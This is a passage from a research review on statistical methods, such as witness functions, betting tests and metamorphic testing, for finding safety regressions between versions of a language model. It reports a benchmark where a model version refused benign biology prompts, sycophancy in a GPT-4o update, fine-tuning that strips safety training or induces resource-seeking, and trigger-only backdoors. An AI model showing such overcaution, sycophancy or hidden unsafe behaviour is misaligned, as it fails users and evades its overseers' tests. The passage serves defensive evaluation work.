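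In a separate comparison of 41 models, Hu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this moved a model's responses by 0.975 on average, slightly more than the difference of 0.943 between models of the same family. A developer who wants to isolate the effect of new training must therefore give both versions the same settings. If the release also changes the default temperature, users will experience both changes, so the developer needs a second comparison at the settings each version will use.

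Abbas and colleagues suggest a more modest use of change detection: picking out requests for inspection. They would pair it with correctness scores, because their measure doesn't detect a change in an answer's content if the model still answers rather than, say, declining.

### Comparing responses by meaning

A test based on embeddings should be less sensitive to a missing space or a reworded refusal. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several responses before and after a change to the prompt or the model. They compute the embedding similarity of each pair of "before" responses, and of each pair made up of one "before" and one "after" response. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They get a p-value by shuffling the responses between the "before" and "after" groups.

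The test reduces each pair of embeddings to a single similarity because a distribution over hundreds of dimensions is hard to estimate from a few responses, and because it was designed to measure how far the responses had moved, not where they had moved to. This makes the test simpler but discards the information needed to build a witness function.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a medical question after being told to act in a particular role. Its responses changed significantly for a comedian and for a reviewer at a machine learning conference, but not for a doctor, a nurse or two other medical roles. This pattern makes sense, although the test also found no significant change for a child or a robot from the future.

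Rauba and colleagues report on a conference poster that GPT-2's responses did not differ significantly from GPT-4's (p = 0.10). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far less capable, so the test must have had little power with the number of responses used. They describe their work as conceptual and note that the results depend on the choice of embedding.

### Betting on a change in toxicity

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, start from scores for a particular behaviour, such as toxicity, instead of the text itself. This makes their test much closer to a test for harm. It works like a series of bets that the two versions' scores differ:

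1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run both versions on a new batch of prompts and score the responses, giving u for the old version and u′ for the new one.
3. For each prompt, multiply the wealth by (1 + f(u) − f(u′))/e^ε, where f is a small neural network with values between −½ and ½.
4. Report a change if the wealth reaches 20, for a false-positive rate of 0.05.
5. Otherwise, train f on all the scores so far and return to step 2.

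The number ε is a tolerance for small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average of f(u) − f(u′) for any such network. If this distance is at most ε, each multiplier averages no more than (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The wealth then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore check the result after every batch and stop at any time.

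Suppose the wealth grows steadily by 3% per prompt when there is no tolerance. It would then pass 20 after 102 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01 it would take 154 prompts, and with a tolerance of 0.03 the wealth would shrink.

This solves a problem with permutation tests, whose exact guarantee covers only versions that do not differ at all. The test also needs no held-out data, because it uses f to bet on each batch before training f on that batch. The distance has the same form as the MMD, with neural networks in place of the kernel's unit ball. The trained network is thus a kind of witness function over scores rather than prompts.

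#### Results

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. They tested these versions against the originals on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For Llama 3, the test detected a difference in almost 80% of cases within 2,000 prompts, even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared each original with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.05.

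The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and average toxicity rose. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the sampling settings alone, and the test detected a change in all five versions. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately tuned to refuse less.

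Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test raised three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. This is above the test's 5% limit on false alarms but could be due to chance.

Like the MMD, this distance can be large whether one model is better or worse than the other. In a translation experiment, for example, the test detected the difference between Llama 3 and a better translator in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

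The test also does not use the prompts to locate a change. In the example of 10,000 harmful prompts, where refusals rose overall but fell by 40 points on one theme, the network would receive only the scores of 0 and 1. The distance between the versions would be less than the change in the total refusal rate, 0.0067, so a tolerance of that size would let the update pass. With no tolerance and enough prompts, the test would detect a change, but only the overall rise in refusals. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the test for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors that only a particular trigger activates.

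### Telling harmful training from harmless training

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses no kernel, but it measures changes in specific safety-related behaviors, which the general change tests cannot do. It fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. It then asked the models about behaviors such as seeking more resources than a task needed, and had another model judge the answers. Training on harmful advice produced a far larger shift than training on correct advice.

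The study first compared two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference chance alone would produce. Most of the noise came from the model under test rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The analysis treated the six paraphrases of each question as one unit because their answers were related. Shuffling near-duplicate prompts independently would overstate the evidence.

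One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of its training advice rose, but only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A witness function could find nothing in these answers because the scores had barely moved, so the safety test has to cover every setting in which people will use the model.

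### What nobody appears to have tried

Two recent papers apply witness functions to language models' text, but neither uses them to compare an old version of a model with a new one. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses the MMD witness as a training reward, so that a model asked to imitate a biased coin produces heads at the right rate. The kernel is 1 when two outcomes match and 0 otherwise, so the witness is how much more often the model gives each outcome than it should. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training cut the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) learns what it calls a witness function to distinguish machine-written text from human writing.

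*AgentProv* (2026) audits API providers by applying an MMD test, with the same kind of matching kernel, to the tools an AI agent chooses. The test is meant to detect a change of model, not harmful tool choices.

The method most similar to the proposed one is PromptSplit, a kernel method that Lotfian and colleagues used to find groups of prompts that two models answer differently. They also tested it on a known change in one model. DeepSeek-R1 answered three groups of prompts twice, under different constraints that shifted its answers in two of the groups, and PromptSplit identified those two. This shows that a kernel method can recover which prompts a change affected, but the groups were few and clearly separate, the change was deliberate, and the researchers did not score safety or calculate p-values. They leave "evolving model families" to future work.

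| Study | What it compared | Measured harm? | Located the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | APIs and published models | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | APIs and trusted copies | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 115 models | No | No |
| Rauba and colleagues | Altered prompts and different models | No | No |
| Richter and colleagues | Models before and after fine-tuning | Yes | No |
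| *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* | Models before and after fine-tuning | Yes | Only among behaviours chosen beforehand |
| Lotfian and colleagues | Different models, and one model under different constraints | No | Yes, groups of prompts |

All seven detected differences of some kind, but none both measured harm and searched for the prompts where it had increased. Model diffing is another way to search. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model writes descriptions of possible differences, which are then tested on held-out prompts.

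As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed a witness function over prompts from the safety scores of two model versions, either for a real update or for a regression that researchers planted. The power figures from the API audits cannot substitute for such a study. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% power is for changes such as quantisation, which can alter the responses to every prompt. Their statistic averages over the prompts, so a change confined to one prompt in 25 would contribute 1/25 as much as the same change on all of them.

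## Do witness points in embedding space mean anything to a reader?

A statistically sound witness function may still be useless to a release team. Its peak is a point in embedding space, given by several hundred numbers, and the team needs to know what kind of prompt that point represents.

Lloyd and Ghahramani raised part of this objection themselves. The witness function is the difference between two density estimates, and in many dimensions such estimates vary so much from sample to sample that they can "destroy the interpretability of the method". They vary because each estimate relies on nearby points, which are scarce in many dimensions. If points are evenly spread, halving the width of a neighbourhood leaves half the points in one dimension but only one in 1,024 in ten dimensions. The witness for worsening, g, also relies on nearby points because it adds up the score changes dᵢ of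 nearby prompts.

To address this, they first reduced the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In one test, they built ten-dimensional data from five clusters, one with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and fitted a model made of five normal distributions. After PCA to two dimensions, the witness function clearly showed which cluster the model had fitted badly, with a p-value of 0.05.

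PCA is riskier when the interesting prompts are rare. If a group makes up a share p of the prompts and lies a distance Δ from the rest, it adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance in that direction. A 2% group adds 0.0196Δ², while a split into two equal halves at the same distance adds 0.25Δ², about 13 times as much. Two-dimensional PCA would keep broad divisions, such as code versus conversation, and probably discard the direction that separates the bedtime stories from other prompts.

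A peak also need not be the embedding of any text. Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, so that texts differ only in direction. The usual measure of closeness is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For two such vectors with cosine c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, and the Gaussian kernel becomes

k = exp(−(1 − c)/σ²)

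Suppose only two prompts got worse, one about forging prescriptions and one about picking locks, and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.3. With σ² = 0.5, the kernel similarities to the two prompts add up to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 at either prompt. Halfway between them, where the cosine with each is 0.81, the sum is 1.36. The witness function therefore peaks at a point that represents neither forgery nor lock-picking and may not match any prompt that someone could write. With σ² = 0.2, the sum is 1.03 at each prompt and 0.76 halfway, so the peak between them disappears. Optimised test locations have the same problem because the search can move them anywhere in the space.

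### Turning a point back into text

The simplest fix is to show the real prompts nearest the peak. This works well if the peak lies inside a tight group. But in the example above, a reader would see a forgery prompt and a lock-picking prompt and might invent a theme to connect them. The list should therefore include each prompt's cosine similarity to the peak. It should also include each prompt's change in score, because the nearest prompts are not necessarily the ones that got worse.

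Another option is to rank only real prompts by g. This adds almost no computation, because the test already uses the similarities between all pairs of prompts. The highest value at a real prompt is often only slightly below the peak of g, and in the two-prompt example it is 8% below. A prompt's own score change should not count towards its rank, otherwise an isolated flip will raise that prompt's rank. The top 20 prompts may still be 20 versions of the same request.

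Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, deal with repetition in MMD-critic, a method for summarising a dataset with real examples. It works in two stages:

1. Choose a small set of "prototypes" that minimises the squared MMD between the prototypes and the whole dataset.
2. Compute the witness function between the dataset and the prototypes, and choose "criticisms", items where it is large in either direction.

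The second stage also rewards variety by adding log det K, where K is the matrix of similarities between the chosen items. For two items with similarity s, this term is log(1 − s²). It is −0.04 when s is 0.2 and −1.66 when s is 0.9, so it heavily penalizes near-duplicates. The same term could add variety to a list of prompts ranked by g, but the analyst would have to scale it down because g is often below 0.01.

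The most ambitious repair is to decode the vector into text, a method called embedding inversion. A decoder learns from many pairs of texts and embeddings to write text that matches a given vector. For a peak with no close neighbours, it could produce a prompt for the team to send to both versions. But the decoder will write something fluent for any vector, including the point halfway between forgery and lock-picking, so the analyst should embed the decoded text again and discard it if it lands far from the peak. A decoder also works only with the embedding model it learned from. A good one makes stored embeddings of private conversations almost as sensitive as the conversations themselves.

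Ranking real prompts is the safest of the three for a release test, because both versions have responded to every prompt on the list. Testers could also use decoded prompts as ideas for further tests.

### Choosing a bandwidth for unit vectors

The bandwidth determines whether a peak corresponds to a topic, a blend of topics or a single prompt. The table gives the kernel similarity of two prompts at four cosines. The last column applies the kernel to the earlier set of 10,000 prompts. Among the themed prompts in that set, 80 more got worse than improved, and among the others, 147 more improved than got worse. The column is calculated for a point at the centre of the theme, assuming it has a cosine of 0.7 with every themed prompt and 0.3 with every other prompt.

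| σ² | Cosine 0.3 | Cosine 0.4 | Cosine 0.7 | Cosine 0.95 | Witness at the theme × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 | +13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 | +7.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.96 | −24.6 |

With σ² = 0.05, only near-duplicates count, so the witness is lower at the centre of the theme than at a single unrelated prompt that happened to flip, where it would be about 1 on the same scale. With σ² = 0.5, unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.25, and there are so many of them that their improvements cancel 83% of the theme's contribution. With σ² = 0.2, they cancel 25%.

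The last row uses the median rule, which sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs. That distance is 1.4 here because nearly all pairs come from different topics. With this setting, the witness is negative at the centre of the theme, as if the new version had become safer on bedtime stories. The median rule would therefore hide the regression, just as the overall average does.

Subtracting the average change, −0.0067, from every dᵢ removes the effect of the general improvement. With the median bandwidth, the witness at the theme then rises to +16 on the table's scale. A positive value now means only that a region did worse than average, so the analyst must check separately that its scores rose.

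Embedding models spread texts out to different degrees, so σ² = 0.2 is not a good default across models. If a model gives even unrelated prompts a cosine of 0.7, for example, that bandwidth is too wide. It is better to choose a bandwidth that separates pairs of prompts a person considers the same kind of request from pairs that are clearly different. The analyst can do this before seeing any scores.

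### Witness points that people could read

In the best early demonstration, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of generative neural network, on images of handwritten digits and had it generate 3,000 more. They compared real and generated digits separately for each numeral, reduced the images to two dimensions with PCA, and displayed the digits nearest the highest peaks of the witness function. These were the kinds of image the network produced too often, and the most obvious fault was a 2 that looked much like a 3.

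To check that the faults weren't peculiar to one network, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained 1,500 more and took a single image from each. Images near the peaks again included wrong numerals, such as a 0 where the network should have drawn a 7. A more advanced model, a deep belief network, mostly drew the right numerals, but its 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s near the peaks looked "ghosted", with parts of the strokes faded. Digits near the troughs, which the model produced too rarely, showed no ghosting. They point out that systematic faults are hard to notice just by looking at random samples from such models.

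Interpreting the digits was easy because anyone can tell a 0 from a 7, the digits were already sorted into classes, and the faults were common enough to appear in a two-dimensional summary. But a reader who sees 20 prompts near a peak of the witness function has to work out what they share without knowing which classes matter.

#### Word features and their limits

Jitkrittum and colleagues got readable results from text. They compared conference papers using one dimension per word, so an optimised test location was a list of word weights. They recorded the five words with the largest weights in each trial, then ranked words by how often they appeared in the top five. When they compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience, the top-ranked words, cut to their stems, included "spike", "markov", "cortex" and "gibb" (from Gibbs sampling, a Bayesian method). The words with the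 smallest weights included "rhino" and "impostor".

Other lists were harder to interpret. The test was very good at telling learning theory from neuroscience, but the top words for that comparison were "polici", "interconnect", "hardwar", "decay" and "histolog". A location can evidently have high power without describing the difference in a way that people recognise. When both samples came from Bayesian papers, with no difference to find, the method still returned a list that included "collabor", "traffic" and "occlus". Readers could easily invent an explanation for that list, so they need to see the p-value before the words.

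Jitkrittum and colleagues also compared photographs of faces with positive and negative expressions. The average test location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines. This was possible because they had aligned the photographs, so each pixel showed roughly the same part of every face.

The dimensions of a modern text embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but preserves all distances, so the Gaussian kernel and the witness function stay the same. The largest coordinates of a peak therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and listing them would not help a reader.

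The analyst can still use word features for prompts. They don't capture the similarity between paraphrases that share no words, which is the main reason to prefer embeddings. But if a regression occurs with a stock phrase, such as "tell me a bedtime story", word features could isolate it better than an embedding that mostly reflects the subject. The analyst can search with both word features and embeddings on the same scores, as long as the significance test accounts for the extra search.

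Sparse autoencoders might combine the two advantages. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rewrite a dense vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. A witness function built on those features could return a list such as "requests framed as fiction" and "questions about medicines". Someone would have to check these names, because they are interpretations. The rewriting also loses some information, possibly including what distinguishes the affected prompts. Researchers don't yet know whether these features make a safety regression easier to find.

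### When the regression does not follow the topic

Embeddings tend to place prompts about the same subject together, but a regression may depend on intent, language or phrasing. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can ask about the same substance in almost the same words. If the new version needlessly refuses the student less often but helps the poisoner more often, prompts where it improved will lie next to prompts where it became less safe.

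A multilingual embedding can hide a regression that affects only one language. Developers often train these embedding models to put translations close together. If the new model version became less safe only on Zulu prompts, those prompts would be scattered across every topic, each surrounded by English prompts on which the model's behavior had not changed. A cruder embedding that kept the languages apart would reveal the regression at once, even though it is worse by the usual standards.

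Indirect evidence suggests that failures often span several topics. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) collected 1,253 test questions that at least one leading model failed, from benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. When he grouped them using only embeddings of the text, 40% of the groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, and 45% of the questions fitted no group. When he grouped them mainly by which of 18 models had failed each question, with a small weight on the text, 87% of the groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, and only 3% of the questions fitted no group.

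Some of that contrast may be artificial. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which may make questions from those benchmarks look more alike than they are. Every leading model failed 836 of the questions, so the groups may also partly reflect difficulty. And the questions measured ability rather than safety.

The approach could still help with a release test. A developer that has run the same prompts on several past versions could describe each prompt by both its text and those versions' responses. The developer would have to leave out responses from the two versions being compared. Otherwise, the search would group prompts by whether the new version had failed on them, and finding that the new version fails on that group would be circular.

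*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) searched for rewordings that break a Qwen model's answers and also found no simple pattern. It grouped the rewordings by surface features, and the strongest of the 12 groups was over-represented by a factor of only about 1.08. The leading groups either depended on specific content or mixed several kinds of rewording. The failures may occur across different kinds of phrasing, or the grouping method may have been too weak to find what they shared. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

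A more direct check starts from known failures. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each requires, and exam questions labelled by subject. They identified the labels on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, then tested whether automatic methods could recover those labels from the questions alone.

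One method, IntegrAI, clusters embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), its descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.25 on average. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out key aspects and could mislead. A second embedding method scored from 1.67 on health questions to 4.53 on mathematics exams. Because the scores combine clustering and description errors, we can't tell from them which step failed. However, they show that an embedding can scatter or blur a failure pattern even when the pattern follows a plain category such as a mathematical skill.

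Before running either model version, an analyst can test whether an embedding groups prompts by a suspected style. For the bedtime stories, the analyst would rewrite 20 plain requests as stories and look at each story's nearest neighbours. If these are mostly other stories, the search can find a regression on stories. If each story's nearest neighbour is the plain request it came from, the search will probably miss the regression. This test makes the search more trustworthy, but the search can still miss regressions in styles nobody thought to test.

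### Which prompts and which words caused the result?

Attribution is another way to make a test result readable. It assigns parts of the result to individual items instead of describing a location. For the witness for worsening, the squared MMD splits exactly into one term per prompt:

MMD² = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ g(xᵢ)

A prompt contributes most when it changed a lot in the same direction as its neighbours, and it contributes a negative term when it changed in the opposite direction. The term is also positive when a prompt and its neighbours all improved, so an analyst looking for regressions should list only prompts for which both dᵢ and g are positive.

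Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, developed a similar score for images, which measures how far the test statistic falls when one image is removed from the data. They tested it on two artificial groups, one with 200 squares and the other with 40 squares and 160 ellipses. The median score was positive for the ellipses and negative for the squares in the mixed group. This is correct because only the ellipses distinguish the two groups.

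They also removed the highest-scoring images step by step and found that the p-value rose. This is weaker support, because removing the items that raise a statistic most will lower it almost by definition. In retinal scans from healthy people and people with diabetic eye disease, the high-scoring images had clear, distinctive patterns, while the low-scoring ones looked more ambiguous.

Their second technique traces the statistic back through the neural network to the regions of each image that affect it most. They worked only with images, but a simple equivalent for text would be to delete a phrase from a prompt, embed the prompt again and see how much g falls. If g falls sharply without the words "bedtime story", the phrase explains why the prompt lies in the affected region. To find out whether the phrase also caused the unsafe response, the team would have to send the shortened prompt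 to both versions and score the new answers.

### What happens when the embedding model changes?

The coordinates of a witness point have meaning only in the embedding model that produced them. A new embedding model may use a different number of dimensions, and even with the same number it will usually place the same text somewhere else. If a team saves the coordinates of a bad region in March and looks them up with a new embedding model in June, the result will be meaningless.

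Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a related failure. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then added random noise to the embeddings without changing the classifiers. ROC-AUC, the probability that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors came with a confidence above 0.8, so someone who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the drop in accuracy.

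The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, but they add noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Adding that to an embedding of length 1 turns the vector by about 31°. The experiment therefore does not show that tiny shifts break a classifier. They also did not measure how far embeddings move in a real update, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

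A shift of that size would also ruin a narrow kernel. If two near-duplicate prompts with a cosine of 0.95 each receive separate noise, their cosine falls to about 0.70. With σ² = 0.05, their kernel similarity falls from 0.37 to 0.002, and they no longer count as neighbours.

A release test can avoid most of this by using one fixed embedding model for both versions, separate from the models under test. If the embeddings came from the old and new versions themselves, the update would change the prompts' positions in the embedding space as well as the answers. When the team replaces the embedding model, it should carry over the text of the prompts in each region rather than their coordinates, and embed the prompts again with the new model.

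Prompts that are neighbours in one embedding space may be far apart in another. The team can check whether a region depends on the embedding model by recomputing g with a second one, which takes little extra work because the responses and scores stay the same. A region that appears in both spaces is less likely to be a quirk of one embedding model. A region that appears in only one may still be real, because some embeddings reflect style or language better than others, so its prompts are worth reading.

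### Can people use what they are shown?

Researchers have run few human studies of examples chosen by a witness function. In a pilot study in the MMD-critic paper, Kim and colleagues showed participants six groups of animals, such as six kinds of fox, and asked which group a new picture belonged to. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Participants were correct 87.5% of the time when each group was represented by prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with all the pictures.

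Only four people took part, and the standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points. Jitkrittum (2017) lists the small number of participants among the open questions in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides about the paper.

Stock and Cisse (2017) found almost no benefit in a larger test, reported in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They gave online workers a similar task with six pictures per group and collected 1,600 valid answers across seven conditions. Accuracy was 53.2% with MMD-critic's prototypes, 50.6% with its prototypes and criticisms, and 49.8% with random pictures. Each figure is uncertain by about 3.2 points, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

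Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped. In their results, however, accuracy rose only for a rival method based on how easily an image fools a classifier (from 55.0% to 57.1%), and it fell for MMD-critic. The favourable result from four people is therefore weak evidence.

These studies asked people to recognise a group, whereas a release team has to say where a model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested that task with slice discovery algorithms, which look for coherent groups of inputs on which a model makes many errors. The model detected objects in photographs. The study had four steps:

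1. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs. As a baseline, the researchers also made 20 random groups of the model's errors.
2. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, with the top 20 photographs from each, and described in words where the model did badly. This gave 180 descriptions, three for each group.
3. The researchers looked for new photographs that matched each description and found at least 15 for 136 of them.
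4. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline of random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline.

Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 photographs were hardly more likely to be correct (the correlation was 0.06). Among those that fitted at least 15, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group. For example, the model may fail on the 20 displayed photographs of trains in snow but do well on hundreds of others.

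A list of prompts near a witness peak would mislead readers if it included only those where the new model behaved less safely. Listing all the nearest prompts, including those where behavior stayed the same or improved, would be fairer. Some bias would remain because the search chose the location for its bad scores, so the team has to test its description of the region on new prompts.

People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, including one where everyone wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Similarly, one employee might describe the prompts at a peak as "medical questions" and a colleague might describe them as "questions from worried parents", which would lead to different fixes. Asking several people to write descriptions independently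 would expose such disagreements before anyone acts on a description.

A correct description is useful only if people can apply it. Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people exam questions and asked whether they would rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo for each. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which IntegrAI had produced in an earlier study, and decided again for the same questions. Eighteen participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

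No comparison group answered twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues attribute the declines to participants matching questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply.

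## How do other ways of finding changed behaviour compare?

The simplest alternative to a witness function is to sort the prompts by hand and count the changes in each group. *RefusalBench* (2026) did this for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, giving each the same 141 biological research prompts five times. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had mostly refused. Of those 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline. The change was statistically clear, but it made the model less helpful with legitimate research rather than less safe. This was easy to see because the benchmark had already graded its prompts by how harmful they were.

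Other methods try to manage without such labels. Some need only the two versions' responses, while others need access to the models' internals.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

Sheng and Lu, who found negative flips in all six of their model updates, also tried to predict which answers would flip. They tested several signals, including these four:

- **Confidence** is the probability that a version gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens.
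- **Likelihood drift** is the difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same written answer.
- **KL divergence** measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities are, either for the options in a multiple-choice question or for each next token.
- **Representation drift** measures the angle between the two versions' internal vectors for the same text.

Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from the new version's confidence alone, using only questions that the old version had answered correctly. They then added one signal at a time and measured the gain in ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85. The table shows the gain from adding likelihood drift on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and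 the harder MATH) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Update | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | −0.005 | +0.079 | −0.012 | +0.069 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.035 | +0.020 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +0.037 | +0.059 | −0.112 | −0.023 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.042 | +0.103 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | −0.065 | +0.055 | +0.215 | +0.075 |

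Likelihood drift helped most often on MATH and the programming problems, but it never helped with all five updates. The gain was largest for Gemma on HumanEval, partly because confidence alone scored 0.42 there, worse than guessing. HumanEval also has very few flips per update, so its figures are noisy. KL divergence between next-token probabilities gave similar results to likelihood drift. Representation drift was the best signal for two of the updates on MATH but close to guessing on GSM8K. Combining signals rarely did better than the best single one.

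#### Is a large change a sign of harm?

On MMLU-Pro, a large change was a more reliable warning of a flip when the old version had answered correctly. Among those questions, a symmetric form of KL divergence ranked flips almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC between 0.94 and 1.00, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 over all questions. Any change from a right answer is a mistake, but a change from a wrong one may be a correction or just a different mistake.

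By the same logic, a large change on a prompt that the old version handled safely is worth checking, while a large change on other prompts may well be an improvement. But a large change from a safe response is weaker evidence of a problem than a large change from a correct exam answer, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal. Sheng and Lu measured correctness, so we don't know how well any of these signals would predict an unsafe response.

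They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This worked most clearly for Gemma on HumanEval, where it repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two cases they report, the signals that compared the versions repaired 27% and 31% of the flips, but accuracy did not improve because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. A developer could use the signals more cautiously, to decide which prompts to run again.

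### Tests that rewrite their own inputs

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. For example, a spam filter that catches an offer of a free iPhone should also catch the same offer of a free smartphone. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, present a tool that uses this idea to compare versions of a text classifier:

1. Apply a set of rewriting rules to labelled examples and keep the pairs that pass automatic checks.
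2. Run both versions on the same pairs.
3. For each rule, keep only the examples whose original text both versions classify correctly.
4. Compare how often each version responds to the rewriting as it should, and flag a regression if the new version's pass rate has fallen by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Block the release if the team has marked that rule as essential.

Hossain and colleagues used ten rules to check three updates across four versions of a small classifier. Across nine combinations of dataset and rule type, they made 81 comparisons and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial edits such as extra spaces, changed capitals or typing errors. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, caused the most regressions, and 8-bit quantisation caused only one.

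In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that stayed correct after extra spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%, which is about 1,800 more failures.

Some of that drop may be less worrying than it looks. Extra spaces can't change the output of a classifier that gives every input the same label, and a model with 46% accuracy on a three-way choice may be partly doing that. Likewise, a language model that refuses everything would pass every test of whether it still refuses reworded prompts. Alteron's step 3 also excludes negative flips on the original examples, so a team would need another test for those.

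Hossain and colleagues tested classifiers, but the method also applies to refusals. In the invented example where the new version complies with criminal requests phrased as bedtime stories, a rule that turned plain requests into stories would expose the regression even if the embedding placed those stories far apart. The result would also be easy to interpret. In a small user study of Alteron, seven of eight participants correctly named the rule that had blocked a release. As with preset categories, though, someone would first have to think of testing bedtime stories.

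### Describing the differences in words

Model diffing looks for systematic differences between two models without starting from a list of behaviours. This would suit a case like the GPT-4o update, where no release test measured sycophancy. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* answers "maybe" to the question of whether model diffing could have prevented that release.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' responses. They collected one response from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The first method uses a language model throughout:

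1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two responses.
2. A program removes the models' names from these descriptions, embeds them and groups similar ones.
3. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions named, and discards the group if that share is below 65%.

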